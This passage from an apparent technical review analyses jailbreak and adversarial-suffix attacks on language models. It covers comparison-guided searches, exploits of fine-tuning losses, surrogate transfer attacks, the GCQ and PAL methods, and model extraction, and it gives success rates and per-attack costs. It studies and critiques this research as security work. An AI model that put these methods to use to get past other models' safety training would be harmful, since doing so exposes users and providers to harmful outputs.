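| Image misclassification | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0% | 93.0% | 5.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 82.5% | 47.4% |
| | Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 0% | 10.5% | 28.1% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 87.7% | 50.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 0% | – | 26.3% |
| Prompt injection | GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | – | 62.5% |
| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
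| | GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | – | 100% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | – | 40% |

Image attacks guided by comparisons were usually much weaker than those guided by log-probabilities. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision was an odd exception, where comparisons worked better despite giving the search less information. Images made on surrogate models beat the comparison-based attacks on every target except Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper calls the image changes imperceptible, but it allowed each pixel value to move by up to an eighth of its range. In one of its published runs, the target's explanations mention a purple square and a large green circle over the fish.

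On prompt injections to the two GPT models, the two signals were equally good. The differences in the table are one case out of 56 in each direction.

The jailbreak result for GPT-4.1 mini is the most surprising, because comparisons beat log-probabilities by 42 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that pushing the model directly towards an agreeable opening may trigger its defences, while a comparison looks harmless. The list of log-probabilities may also have left out the target token on some requests.

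GPT-4o mini is missing from the jailbreak results because it consistently refused to make the comparisons, so the search had no signal. The same model answered comparisons about images and prompt injections. Refusals can therefore block this attack, but only on questions the model recognises as harmful.

For jailbreaks, the comparisons concerned only how the reply would begin, so they share the weakness of target strings.

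### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. Their best evidence comes from the Qwen family, where the attack fooled the 3-billion-parameter model on 3 of the 57 images, the 7-billion one on 12 and the 72-billion one on 27. The smallest model always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the order, so its answers were no use to the attacker. But the search with log-probabilities fooled it 93% of the time, so it wasn't robust.

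The rest of the evidence is mixed. The attack worked on 15 images with one Llama vision model and 16 with the other. Among the Claude models, it worked on 26 images with Haiku 3.5, the smallest, but on 8 with Sonnet 3.7 and 15 with Opus 4. It fooled GPT-4o mini on 29 images and the newer GPT-5 mini on 20. On jailbreaks, the attack's success rate fell from 100% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 40% for Sonnet 4. The 40% figure contradicts the paper's statement that the attack reached at least 98% on all models.

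The prompt injection results can't settle the question because the test differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 had extra defensive instructions, and the wording of the injections varied between models. Even with those instructions, GPT-4o mini was more vulnerable than GPT-4o.

A better model can probably compare inputs more accurately but also resist the resulting attack more strongly. The first effect is stronger in the Qwen family. The second seems stronger among the Claude models, though their size, age and safety training all vary together. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence in 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found the best calibration in the largest models it tested, but the newer Gemma 3 models did worse than the original Gemma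 family. Larger models may still be more consistent. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), their confidence varied less across differently worded questions. These tests all used ordinary questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models compare attack prompts.

The starting prompts also inflate the jailbreak rates. Zhang and colleagues began with the tailored templates of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which alone succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. They tried random starts on two models. The success rate stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1-70B but fell from 100% to 78% on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9. The effect on the other models is unknown.

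Some searches were so short that a few random changes to the suffix might have succeeded without the comparisons. The average on GPT-4.1 mini was 4.9 queries. A run that accepted changes at random would show how much the comparisons helped, but the paper doesn't include one for jailbreaks.

The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of the targets, and GPT-4o mini. Both are small models, and the paper gives no error rates for them. A 100% success rate here isn't comparable to one from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge. The judge's leniency matters less for the comparison between signals, provided both searches used the same judge. That comparison supports the more modest claim that a model's choices can guide a search when its interface returns only text.

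Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such comparisons, restricting statements of confidence on security-sensitive questions, and watching for long runs of similar queries. The first two measures could hinder people with good reasons to ask, such as a developer who wants to know which of two system prompts is easier to subvert.

### Training loss from fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning services let customers train a private copy of a closed model on their own examples, and report a training loss that measures how far the model's output is from the desired text. This loss is nearly the same as the loss L(x) that attackers minimise when they can see log-probabilities.

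*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that the noisy losses from Google's Gemini fine-tuning service could guide a search for prompt injections. They reported success rates between 65% and 82% against Gemini models on a public set of injection tests. Unlike a judge's grade, the signal came from the target itself, and an attacker needed only a developer account.

Labunets and colleagues reported the attack to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the settings customers could choose, so that an attacker could no longer match the reported losses to individual inputs. Removing the losses altogether would have been more drastic, because developers use them to see whether their training is working. Labunets and colleagues argue that the tighter limits also make the service less useful to legitimate customers, who rely on fine control over those settings.

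## Attacks built on a surrogate model and replayed on the target

An attacker who gets no useful score from the target can run the whole search on a surrogate and then send the finished suffix to the target. The provider receives no queries during the search, so rate limits and hidden log-probabilities don't hinder it. But the attacker also gets no feedback from the target during the search, so this transfer attack works only if the target shares the weakness found in the surrogate.

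### One suffix for several models and requests

The attacker starts by choosing one or more open models as surrogates and a set of practice requests, each with its own target string. The search then looks for a single suffix x that minimises the total loss over all of them, where Lₘᵣ is the loss on model m for request r:

L(x) = Σₘ Σᵣ Lₘᵣ(x)

Zou and colleagues adapted GCG to optimize one suffix across several models and requests. They added up the gradients from all the models and requests to shortlist token swaps, and added up the losses to choose between the candidates. They limited the size of each gradient before adding them so that no single request would dominate. They began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25. The attacker then appends the finished suffix to new requests and sends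 them to the target.

A simple model shows why several surrogates should help. Suppose each model's loss is the sum of a part that all models share and a part peculiar to that model:

Lₘ(x) = S(x) + Dₘ(x)

A search that tests hundreds of thousands of candidates on one surrogate will tend to pick a suffix whose D happens to be very low on that surrogate. The target has a different D, so this low value doesn't carry over. If D has a standard deviation of 2 and is independent between models, averaging over four surrogates cuts the standard deviation to 1, and the shared part S has more influence on which suffix is chosen. If the surrogates are closely related, with a correlation of 0.8 between their D values, the standard deviation falls only to 1.84, so using four is hardly better than using one.

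GCG makes it hard to choose unrelated surrogates. Each gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, so the attacker can sum gradients only across models that share a tokenizer, and such models often come from the same family.

Optimising a suffix over several requests should help in the same way, because a suffix tuned to one request may depend on its wording. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised over 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones, while suffixes optimised separately for each request worked only 56% of the time. But the benefit depends on the search method. With AutoPrompt, the shared suffix worked on 35% of new requests and the separate ones on 45%.

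A longer search can also make transfer worse. In a run with four surrogates, the success rate on black-box models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates did not rise. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting. They still replayed the suffix with the lowest loss from each 500-step run, so a different stopping rule might have given higher rates.

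### The transfer results of 2023

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes. Two came from separate runs on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and the third from a run that added Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, two other open chat models. They then tried the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests.

| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
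| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

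Later authors have cited these results as 46% on GPT-4, 66% on Bard and 2% on Claude. Those figures come from the last row, which counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. No single short suffix did better than 34.5% on GPT-4, 36.1% on PaLM 2 or 1.8% on Claude 2. The 66% is for PaLM 2, not Google's Bard chatbot, and it allows up to 32 replies per request, because eight were sampled with each suffix. The paper's text gives 53.6% for GPT-4 and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

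Adding the Guanaco models raised the success rate from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude Instant 1 but lowered it from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes together worked well on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

Some of the targets were easy to jailbreak by other means. On Pythia-12B, an open model, the suffixes succeeded almost every time, but so did the plain instruction to start with "Sure, here's". On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed, and got nearly all of them to work. The low rates for Claude may be partly due to a separate filter, as Zou and colleagues suspected that its chat interface blocked some prompts before they reached the model.

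### Weaker transfer in replications

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, made three suffixes with each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco surrogates and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate above that of the request alone.

Six of the 13 models, two each from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. The average gain on all six was close to zero. Transfer was patchy on the other seven, which had learned to refuse mainly by imitating example answers. The suffixes from Vicuna worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, for example, but OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted them. Two other search methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, gave similarly poor transfer.

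This experiment may have understated transfer for two reasons. Its judge, Llama Guard, missed many successful jailbreaks in the comparison by Chao and colleagues. The searches also averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in the original work, so the suffixes may have overfitted.

Meade and colleagues partly ruled out both problems by repeating the original procedure, with 500 steps, 388 new requests and a judge that looks for refusal phrases. Their results were similar to those of Zou and colleagues on the four open models that both teams had tested. They found no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the original paper did not report any transfer results. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The original results therefore seem to hold for most of the models tested, but they poorly predicted results on better-defended models.

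Using a well-defended model as the surrogate didn't help in these tests. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. But the search often failed on the surrogate too. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that same model by only 4 percentage points on average. If a suffix doesn't work on the surrogate, its failure on another model is weak evidence about transfer. Meade and colleagues conclude only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for these models, not that none exist.

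Preference optimisation alone doesn't explain the resistance either. When the team applied one form of it to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, GCG broke that model as quickly as it broke a version trained only on example answers. They suggested the model was too small or had too little training data.

The first version of the paper, by Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), had a stronger title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. "Universal" here means that a suffix works on many models. The word also commonly means that one suffix works on many requests, and their results support universality in that sense. On the models trained by imitation, suffixes that worked on the practice requests usually worked on new ones too, including some on quite different subjects.

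### Results on newer models

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report transfer results for several newer models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from 2025. They used a suffix attack designed for transfer and 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the replies, and a score above 5 counted as a success. The first row of the table shows the attack's success rate on the surrogate itself.

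| Target | Suffixes from Qwen-2.5-7B | Suffixes from Llama-3-8B | Suffixes from Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 89% | 38% | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2-14B | 3% | 16% | 2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |

Apart from those for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, most of these rates are low. The table has no success rates for the requests without a suffix, so some of the successes may have needed no attack. With 100 requests per cell, differences of a few points could be chance. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are small, fast models that were far from the frontier by 2026, so the table is weak evidence about the most capable current systems.

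Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues also found low rates in *AnchorRep* (September 2026), though on older open models. They replayed suffixes from five surrogates on five undefended models, using requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. On average, 5.3% succeeded, with the highest rate, 11.8%, on Mistral-7B. In their main test, which used different requests and 20 surrogates, the rate on Mistral-7B was 36%, so the choice of requests and surrogates can change a model's apparent vulnerability to transfer about threefold.

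### Distillation and shared training data

Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers helped their attacks transfer to GPT models. They noted that attacks on image classifiers had transferred better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. To test the idea, they proposed distilling other targets, such as Claude and GPT-4, and checking whether suffixes from the copies worked better. A caption in their paper mentions LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs, which suggests they had already run part of this test, but it is probably a slip because the discussion describes the test as future work.

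Later evidence for this explanation is mixed. In tests by Du and colleagues, suffixes from Vicuna-13B worked on only 2% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while suffixes from Llama-3-8B, which isn't known to be a distilled copy of any GPT model, worked on 14%. The version of Vicuna, the attack and the judge had all changed since 2023, and OpenAI may have trained its model to resist such suffixes. Still, distillation didn't guarantee transfer. Distillation also can't explain why adding the Guanaco models helped so much against Claude Instant 1, because their developers didn't train them on Claude's answers.

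A distilled copy can also be much easier to attack than its original. Meade and colleagues trained a Llama-2 base model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy learned to refuse harmful requests almost as often as the original, but 100 steps of GCG produced suffixes that raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the copy and not at all on the original. An attacker who used such a copy as a surrogate would quickly find a suffix that works on it, but the suffix might exploit a weakness that the original doesn't have.

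A broader version of the same explanation is that models share training data. Most developers train on large amounts of web text, so their models may learn many of the same associations. Zou and colleagues thought this might account for some of the transfer to Claude and Bard. Parts of their suffixes were also readable English. One contained what looked like a garbled instruction to restate the request after an agreeable opening, which any model that follows instructions might obey. They thought suffixes became more readable when they combined more models and requests, but did not measure this. If they were right, this would be one way that averaging favours what the models have in common.

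Outsiders can't test the effect of shared data directly on closed models, because the companies don't disclose what they trained on.

### Similar internal representations

Some researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. As a language model processes a prompt, it represents it as a vector, or long list of numbers. Earlier research found that the vectors for harmful and harmless prompts differ on average along one direction, called the refusal direction. Moving a prompt's vector along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving it the other way makes it less likely to.

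Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked whether successful suffixes move prompts away from refusal. They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four small open models, 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, and measured two effects on the prompt's vector:

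- the push, which is how far the suffix moves the vector away from refusal;
- the orthogonal shift, which is how far it moves the vector in all other directions.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first number measure refusal. If a suffix changes a request's vector from (5, 2) to (1, 4), the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests in all four models. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. The orthogonal shift mattered less once the analysis controlled for the push, and its effect became negative on two models. Similarity in meaning between the practice request and the new one predicted little about whether a suffix would work.

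These figures are for transfer between requests on one model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analysed only Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The push again predicted success when suffixes moved from Llama to Qwen. From Qwen to Llama, too few attacks succeeded to show any pattern.

The push describes what a working suffix does, but it doesn't explain why a suffix found on one model should have the same effect on another. An attacker can't measure the push on a closed target, since that requires access to the model's internal vectors. Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards a larger push raised successes on Llama 3.2 from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 attempts (1.4% to 2.1%) in the best of six settings. The two strongest settings did worse than ordinary GCG, and all the attempts were on Llama 3.2 itself.

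Wertheizer and colleagues addressed the question between models more directly. They measured how similarly two models organise the same prompts, using a method called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, the method builds a table, K, of how similar the model's internal vectors are for every pair of prompts, after subtracting the average. It then compares the two tables:

CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂))

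Here tr(K₁K₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The vectors can have different lengths because CKA compares only the tables.

Within a model family, attacks transferred much better between models with a higher CKA, a measure of how similar their representations are (rank correlation 0.91). Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs had somewhat less transfer. Three other similarity measures also showed a positive correlation within families and a negative one between them. Similarity therefore explains transfer only within families, although the paper's abstract presents it as a general explanation. An attacker who uses an open model to target a closed one is usually working between families, where the correlation was negative. Even within families,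 the strong correlation doesn't show that similar representations cause transfer, because models in one family also tend to share training data and tokenizers.

The researchers also trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model, which cut the success rate of transferred suffixes on Mistral-7B from 36% to 1.1%. This drop is consistent with similarity causing transfer, but the models may also have become better at refusing, because the training moved harmful prompts towards the refusal direction. It also lowered the success rate of attacks optimised directly on the defended models in 21 of 25 tests, though some of these attacks still succeeded often. Training for dissimilarity alone also cut attacks to near zero, but at that strength it damaged the models' replies to harmless requests too. That result doesn't settle whether similarity causes transfer, because a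 model that writes gibberish can't give a harmful answer.

### The surrogate's safety training

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes developed on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes developed on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. They describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned model, meaning its safety training is stronger. One possible reason for the difference is that a suffix strong enough to overcome Llama 3.2's refusals is more than strong enough for a model with weaker refusals.

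One pair of models isn't enough to tell whether the suffixes transferred because the surrogate was good or because the target was weak. Qwen was the easiest of the four models to attack with suffixes developed on the target itself, so it might have been vulnerable to suffixes from almost any source.

Du and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested suffixes from three surrogates on the same seven targets. Llama-3-8B was the hardest of the three to attack directly, yet its suffixes transferred best. They worked on an average of 20.75% of requests to the four open targets, compared with 16% for Vicuna-13B and 10% for Qwen-2.5-7B. On the three closed targets, the averages were 15%, 2% and 10.3%. This fits the idea that a better-defended surrogate produces stronger suffixes. But the three surrogates differ in many other ways, and Vicuna-13B's suffixes did better than Qwen-2.5-7B's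 on the open targets but worse on the closed ones.

Family resemblance mattered little here. Qwen-2.5-7B's suffixes worked on only 3% of requests to Qwen2-14B, while those from Llama-3-8B worked on 16%.

The failures that Meade and colleagues saw with Llama-2 surrogates may mark the limit of this pattern, although they seem to contradict it. If the surrogate is so well defended that the search rarely succeeds, the attacker has no strong suffix to replay. The best surrogate would then be hard to break but still breakable with the attacker's search method and budget. A direct test would vary the strength of safety training while keeping the rest of the surrogate the same, but no experiment described here did this.

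### Transfer to fine-tuned copies

Companies often build products by fine-tuning an open model, so it matters whether suffixes made on the original still work on the fine-tuned version. Du and colleagues fine-tuned three models specifically to defeat suffix attacks, and report that suffixes made on the originals had a success rate of zero on the fine-tuned versions. This result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning protects a model.

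The TrapSuffix defence uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The developer chooses 100 rare tokens as traps. Training then makes suffixes that contain a trap token score better in the attacker's search than similar suffixes without one, while keeping the model's replies harmless. The search should either get stuck on a useless suffix or find a working one that contains a trap token, which the provider can recognise.

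Du and colleagues attribute the failed transfer to LoRA adaptation in general, but they did not test a version they had fine-tuned with LoRA for an ordinary purpose, such as answering customers' questions. The transfer between Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco models is evidence against their explanation, since all three are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA models.

Their way of counting successes also makes the defence look stronger. They count an attack as a failure if its suffix contains a trap token, even when the model gives a harmful reply. Across five attacks on three defended models, with 100 requests each, they recorded 124 jailbreaks, 109 of which involved a trap token. The models therefore gave harmful replies in about 8% of 1,500 cases, but only 1% counted as successes. The abstract puts the rate below 0.01%, apparently because the 0.01 in the results table, which is a fraction, was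 read as a percentage.

The evidence is mixed on whether such a defence also makes an open model less useful as a surrogate. With the defence, the average success rate on open targets fell from 20.75% to 8% for suffixes built on Llama-3-8B, but rose from 10% to 14.5% for those built on Qwen-2.5-7B. An attacker can also keep using the original version of a model once its weights are public.

### Why images may transfer better

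Changes to images can transfer much more reliably than suffixes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, images made using only surrogate models caused GPT-4o mini to misidentify the object in the picture in 92.9% of cases, but Claude Opus 4 in only 31.6%. Making a model misidentify an object is a very different task from getting it to give a harmful answer.

Developers want every vision model to recognise a fish as a fish, and they train on similar photographs, so different models should tend to agree about objects. Zou and colleagues discuss a theory from research on image classifiers that models also learn faint patterns, which help predict the right label but can be altered by small pixel changes. If several models rely on the same patterns, they may all label an image that imitates a dog's patterns as a dog.

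Models probably differ more in how they refuse requests than in how they label images. Each developer decides which requests its model should refuse, writes its own training examples and may add separate filters, so a suffix that overcomes one model's refusals may have little effect on another's. A jailbreak must get past this training and then keep the model answering the request for the whole reply, whereas an image attack only has to change a label, which the target has no reason to refuse to give.

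With an image, the attacker can also slightly adjust more than 100,000 pixel values instead of swapping 20 tokens, so a search is more likely to find a change that works on several surrogates at once.

If this account is right, the size of the search space explains only part of the difference, and an image designed to jailbreak a model should transfer less well than one that changes an object's label. The surrogate and the target might interpret the altered image in the same way, but the target's safety training would still affect whether it answered the harmful request. The high rate on GPT-4o mini is therefore poor evidence that image jailbreaks transfer. It is more relevant to systems that act on a model's interpretation of an image, such as those that screen uploaded photographs, where a wrong label may be enough for the attack to succeed.

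## Surrogates combined with queries to the target

A pure transfer attack gets no feedback from the target, while a search that uses only the target spends most of its queries on candidates that make the suffix worse. An attacker who can read the target's scores can combine the two methods. At each step, the attacker scores many candidates with a surrogate on their own machine, discards most of them, and queries the target to score the rest. Attacks on image classifiers already used surrogates this way in 2019.

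### Why a poor surrogate can still be a good filter

Suppose the attacker of the restaurant's chatbot has a suffix with a loss of 7.5 on the target. The loss is the negative logprob of "Plums", so lower is better for the attacker. The attacker generates five variants of the suffix.

| Variant | Loss on the surrogate | Loss on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| B | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 7.4 |
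| D | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| E | 4.6 | 8.3 |

This surrogate is useless for pure transfer. With variant A, the surrogate gives "Plums" a probability of 0.67, so a transfer attack would stop searching and send A to the target. The target would give "Plums" a probability of 0.0004, which is lower than before the change.

The surrogate works well as a filter. An attacker who drops the two variants with the highest surrogate loss and scores the other three on the target finds B, the best of the five, with three queries instead of five.

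The saving can be much larger when good candidates are rare. If 1% of random token swaps lower the target's loss, a batch of 32 has a 28% chance of containing at least one improvement. If the surrogate's shortlist raises the share to 5%, the chance rises to 81% for the same number of queries.

In a pure transfer attack, the surrogate's mistakes accumulate over hundreds of steps. A combined attack uses the target's scores to choose which candidate to keep at each step, so the surrogate only has to rank small changes to the current suffix better than chance.

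### GCQ and exact strings

Hayase and colleagues call their attack Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ). They first tried it on open models, counting a success only if the model printed an exact harmful string. Pure transfer produced none of the strings in any of the four pairings tested, which included both directions between Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. GCQ obtained 38.8% of them from Vicuna-7B with Vicuna-13B as the surrogate, and 79.1% with Vicuna-7B as its own surrogate. An attacker who had the target's weights wouldn't need a surrogate, so the 79.1% is best read as an upper limit.

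The gap between 38.8% and 79.1% shows how much a mismatched surrogate can weaken an attack, even within one model family. The drop was small when Vicuna-13B guided an attack on Vicuna-33B, so Vicuna-13B seems to resemble the larger version more than the smaller one.

It isn't clear that using Vicuna-13B as a surrogate was better than using none. Random swaps alone had worked well on Vicuna-7B, and a surrogate that consistently ranks good swaps low could do worse than choosing swaps at random.

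The main test was on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, OpenAI's text-completion model, with Mistral-7B as the surrogate. At each step, Mistral scored 8,192 single-token variants of the best suffix so far, and the attacker then queried the target to score only the 32 with the lowest loss, or one in 256. Hayase and colleagues considered Mistral unsuitable for pure transfer because this version had no safety training, so a suffix that worked on it would not have had to overcome any refusals.

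GCQ produced 79.6% of the 574 strings for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents each. The whole run cost $80.

Part of this success came from starting with a prompt that repeats the target string. This solved 28% of cases without any search, while random starts mostly failed. The search solved about 72% of the remaining strings within 10 cents and 81% within 20 cents. All the main runs used Mistral, so they don't show how much the filter added.

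These rates are far higher than the 38.8% on Vicuna-7B, even though the tests on open models allowed nearly 400 times as many queries. This is probably because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct tends to continue a repeated string, which made it an unusually easy target for this starting prompt. The results are therefore weak evidence about chat models trained to refuse.

GCQ succeeded on 97.9% of target strings with at most 20 tokens, the length of its prompt, but did much worse on longer ones. When Hayase and colleagues doubled the prompt to 40 tokens and the budget to $2, it succeeded on all 39 of the longer strings that had failed, at an average cost of 41 cents. A longer prompt has room for a full copy of the target and also gives the search more tokens to change, so this test doesn't show which of these explains the improvement.

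### PAL's success rates and costs

PAL divides the work between surrogate and target in the same way to produce jailbreaks. Sitawarin and colleagues first attacked the surrogate, Vicuna-7B, to get a starting suffix. They then used its gradients to propose token swaps and its loss to cut each batch of 128 candidates to 32. They scored those 32 on the target, dropping weak candidates early as in RAL. Optionally, they also trained the surrogate on the target's responses to make the two models more alike.

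They tested 50 harmful requests with a budget of 25,000 queries each, and judged the replies by hand as they had for RAL.

| Target | Attack | Harmful replies, by human count | Exact target string | Mean queries per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TAP | 4% | 0% | 66 | $3.85 |
| | PAL | 48% | 38% | 10,700 | $1.54 |
| | PAL, surrogate fitted | 42% | 36% | 13,400 | $1.93 |
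| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | TAP | 80% | 4% | 23 | $1.34 |
| | PAL | 78% | 28% | 1,700 | $0.24 |
| | PAL, surrogate fitted | 84% | 18% | 2,800 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | TAP | 58% | 8% | 29 | $1.68 |
| | PAL | 70% | 16% | 3,700 | $0.53 |
| | PAL, surrogate fitted | 74% | 12% | 6,100 | $0.88 |

The fairest comparison with TAP is on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, where Sitawarin and colleagues ran both attacks and labelled the replies themselves. For the other two targets, they took TAP's human-judged rates from its original paper. There, people labelled only the reply that TAP's evaluator rated highest for each request, whereas a PAL attack counted as a success if any of its replies was harmful. This looser criterion may explain PAL's four-point lead on GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, but PAL's lead on Llama-2-7B is too large to explain this way.

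On GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, PAL sent the target more than a hundred times as many queries as TAP but cost about half as much per success. At January 2024 prices, a full TAP attack cost $5.34, including $4.21 for GPT-4 to evaluate prompts and replies and $0.02 for the target. A full PAL attack cost $3.60, with $1.45 for the target and $2.15 for a rented graphics card. Neither figure includes the time people spent reading replies.

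The costs per success also leave out failed attacks. If each failure cost as much as a full run, including them would bring the cost of a jailbreak on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 to about $2.14 for the fitted version of PAL and $5.55 for TAP.

On Llama-2-7B, PAL without fitting succeeded on 48% of requests, compared with 26% for RAL, which has no surrogate. This is the best evidence that the surrogate helped, but PAL also started from a suffix that already worked on Vicuna, so some of the improvement may come from that suffix rather than from the surrogate's filtering.

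### Fitting the surrogate during the attack

There is only weak evidence that training the surrogate on the target's replies made it a better filter. With this training, human-judged success rose from 78% to 84% on one GPT-3.5 version and from 70% to 74% on the other, but fell from 48% to 42% on Llama-2-7B. Each target was tested on 50 requests, so each change amounts to only two or three requests. Exact matches with the target string became less common on all three models, and successful attacks took more queries on average.

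Fitting the surrogate made its loss and the target's move together. In a test with Llama-2-13B as the target, both losses fell with fitting, whereas an unfitted surrogate's loss rose or levelled off while the target's fell.

The unfitted surrogate was useful even though its loss moved the wrong way. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the two losses agree across random candidates but not across the ones the search selects. The five invented variants above show a similar effect. The surrogate's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the target's across all five, but −0.5 among the three that pass the filter. The correlation falls because the filter removes the candidates that both models score badly, and the models rank the rest differently.

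The search can also push the surrogate's loss too low. Across PAL runs on Llama-2-7B without fitting, the target's loss was lowest when the surrogate's was about 0.75. Runs that reduced the surrogate's loss further did worse on the target, much as longer searches did in pure transfer attacks.

### Surrogates copied from the target beforehand

An attacker can also train the surrogate before the attack begins, using only the text of the target's answers to ordinary questions. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes such copies as "training ranges", where an attacker can look for weaknesses before attacking the original.

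In *Model Leeching*, an early example, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo about 100,000 questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset, and received 83,335 usable answers in 48 hours for $50. They trained a much smaller model on most of these answers, and its answers to the remaining questions were identical to ChatGPT's 73% of the time.

Much of that agreement probably came from both models giving the correct answer. The researchers also trained models on SQuAD's own answers instead of ChatGPT's. The copies matched ChatGPT more often than these models did, but by 10.49% at most.

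Birch and colleagues then used their copy to choose misleading sentences that caused wrong answers when added to a passage. Such sentences had worked on ChatGPT 26% of the time, and choosing them with the copy raised the success rate by 11%. This attack makes a model misread a text, so it doesn't show that a copy helps with jailbreaks. The results also don't show that the copying was necessary, because a model trained on SQuAD's own answers might have worked as well.

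A copy can match the target's abilities without imitating its wording. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of training an 8-billion-parameter copy of Llama-3.3-70B with 1,000 queries. The copy made by one method, Model Leeching, scored 61.05% on standard tests, close to the best copy's 61.12%. But its text was the least like the target's, with a similarity score of 0.073 compared with 0.349 for the closest copy, probably because Model Leeching keeps only the extracted answers.

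More data didn't reliably help either. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000, the accuracy of Model Leeching's copy dropped sharply. Copies trained directly on the target's full answers stayed accurate as the data grew, but by 10,000 queries their wording was much less like the target's. None of these measures shows whether a suffix that works on the copy will also work on the target.

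### Training on harmless answers

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that copies of models have similar weaknesses to the originals. Mu, He and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly for jailbreaks in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*. They trained an open model on a target's answers to almost entirely harmless requests, attacked that model, and then sent three finished prompts per harmful request to the target. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the three worked.

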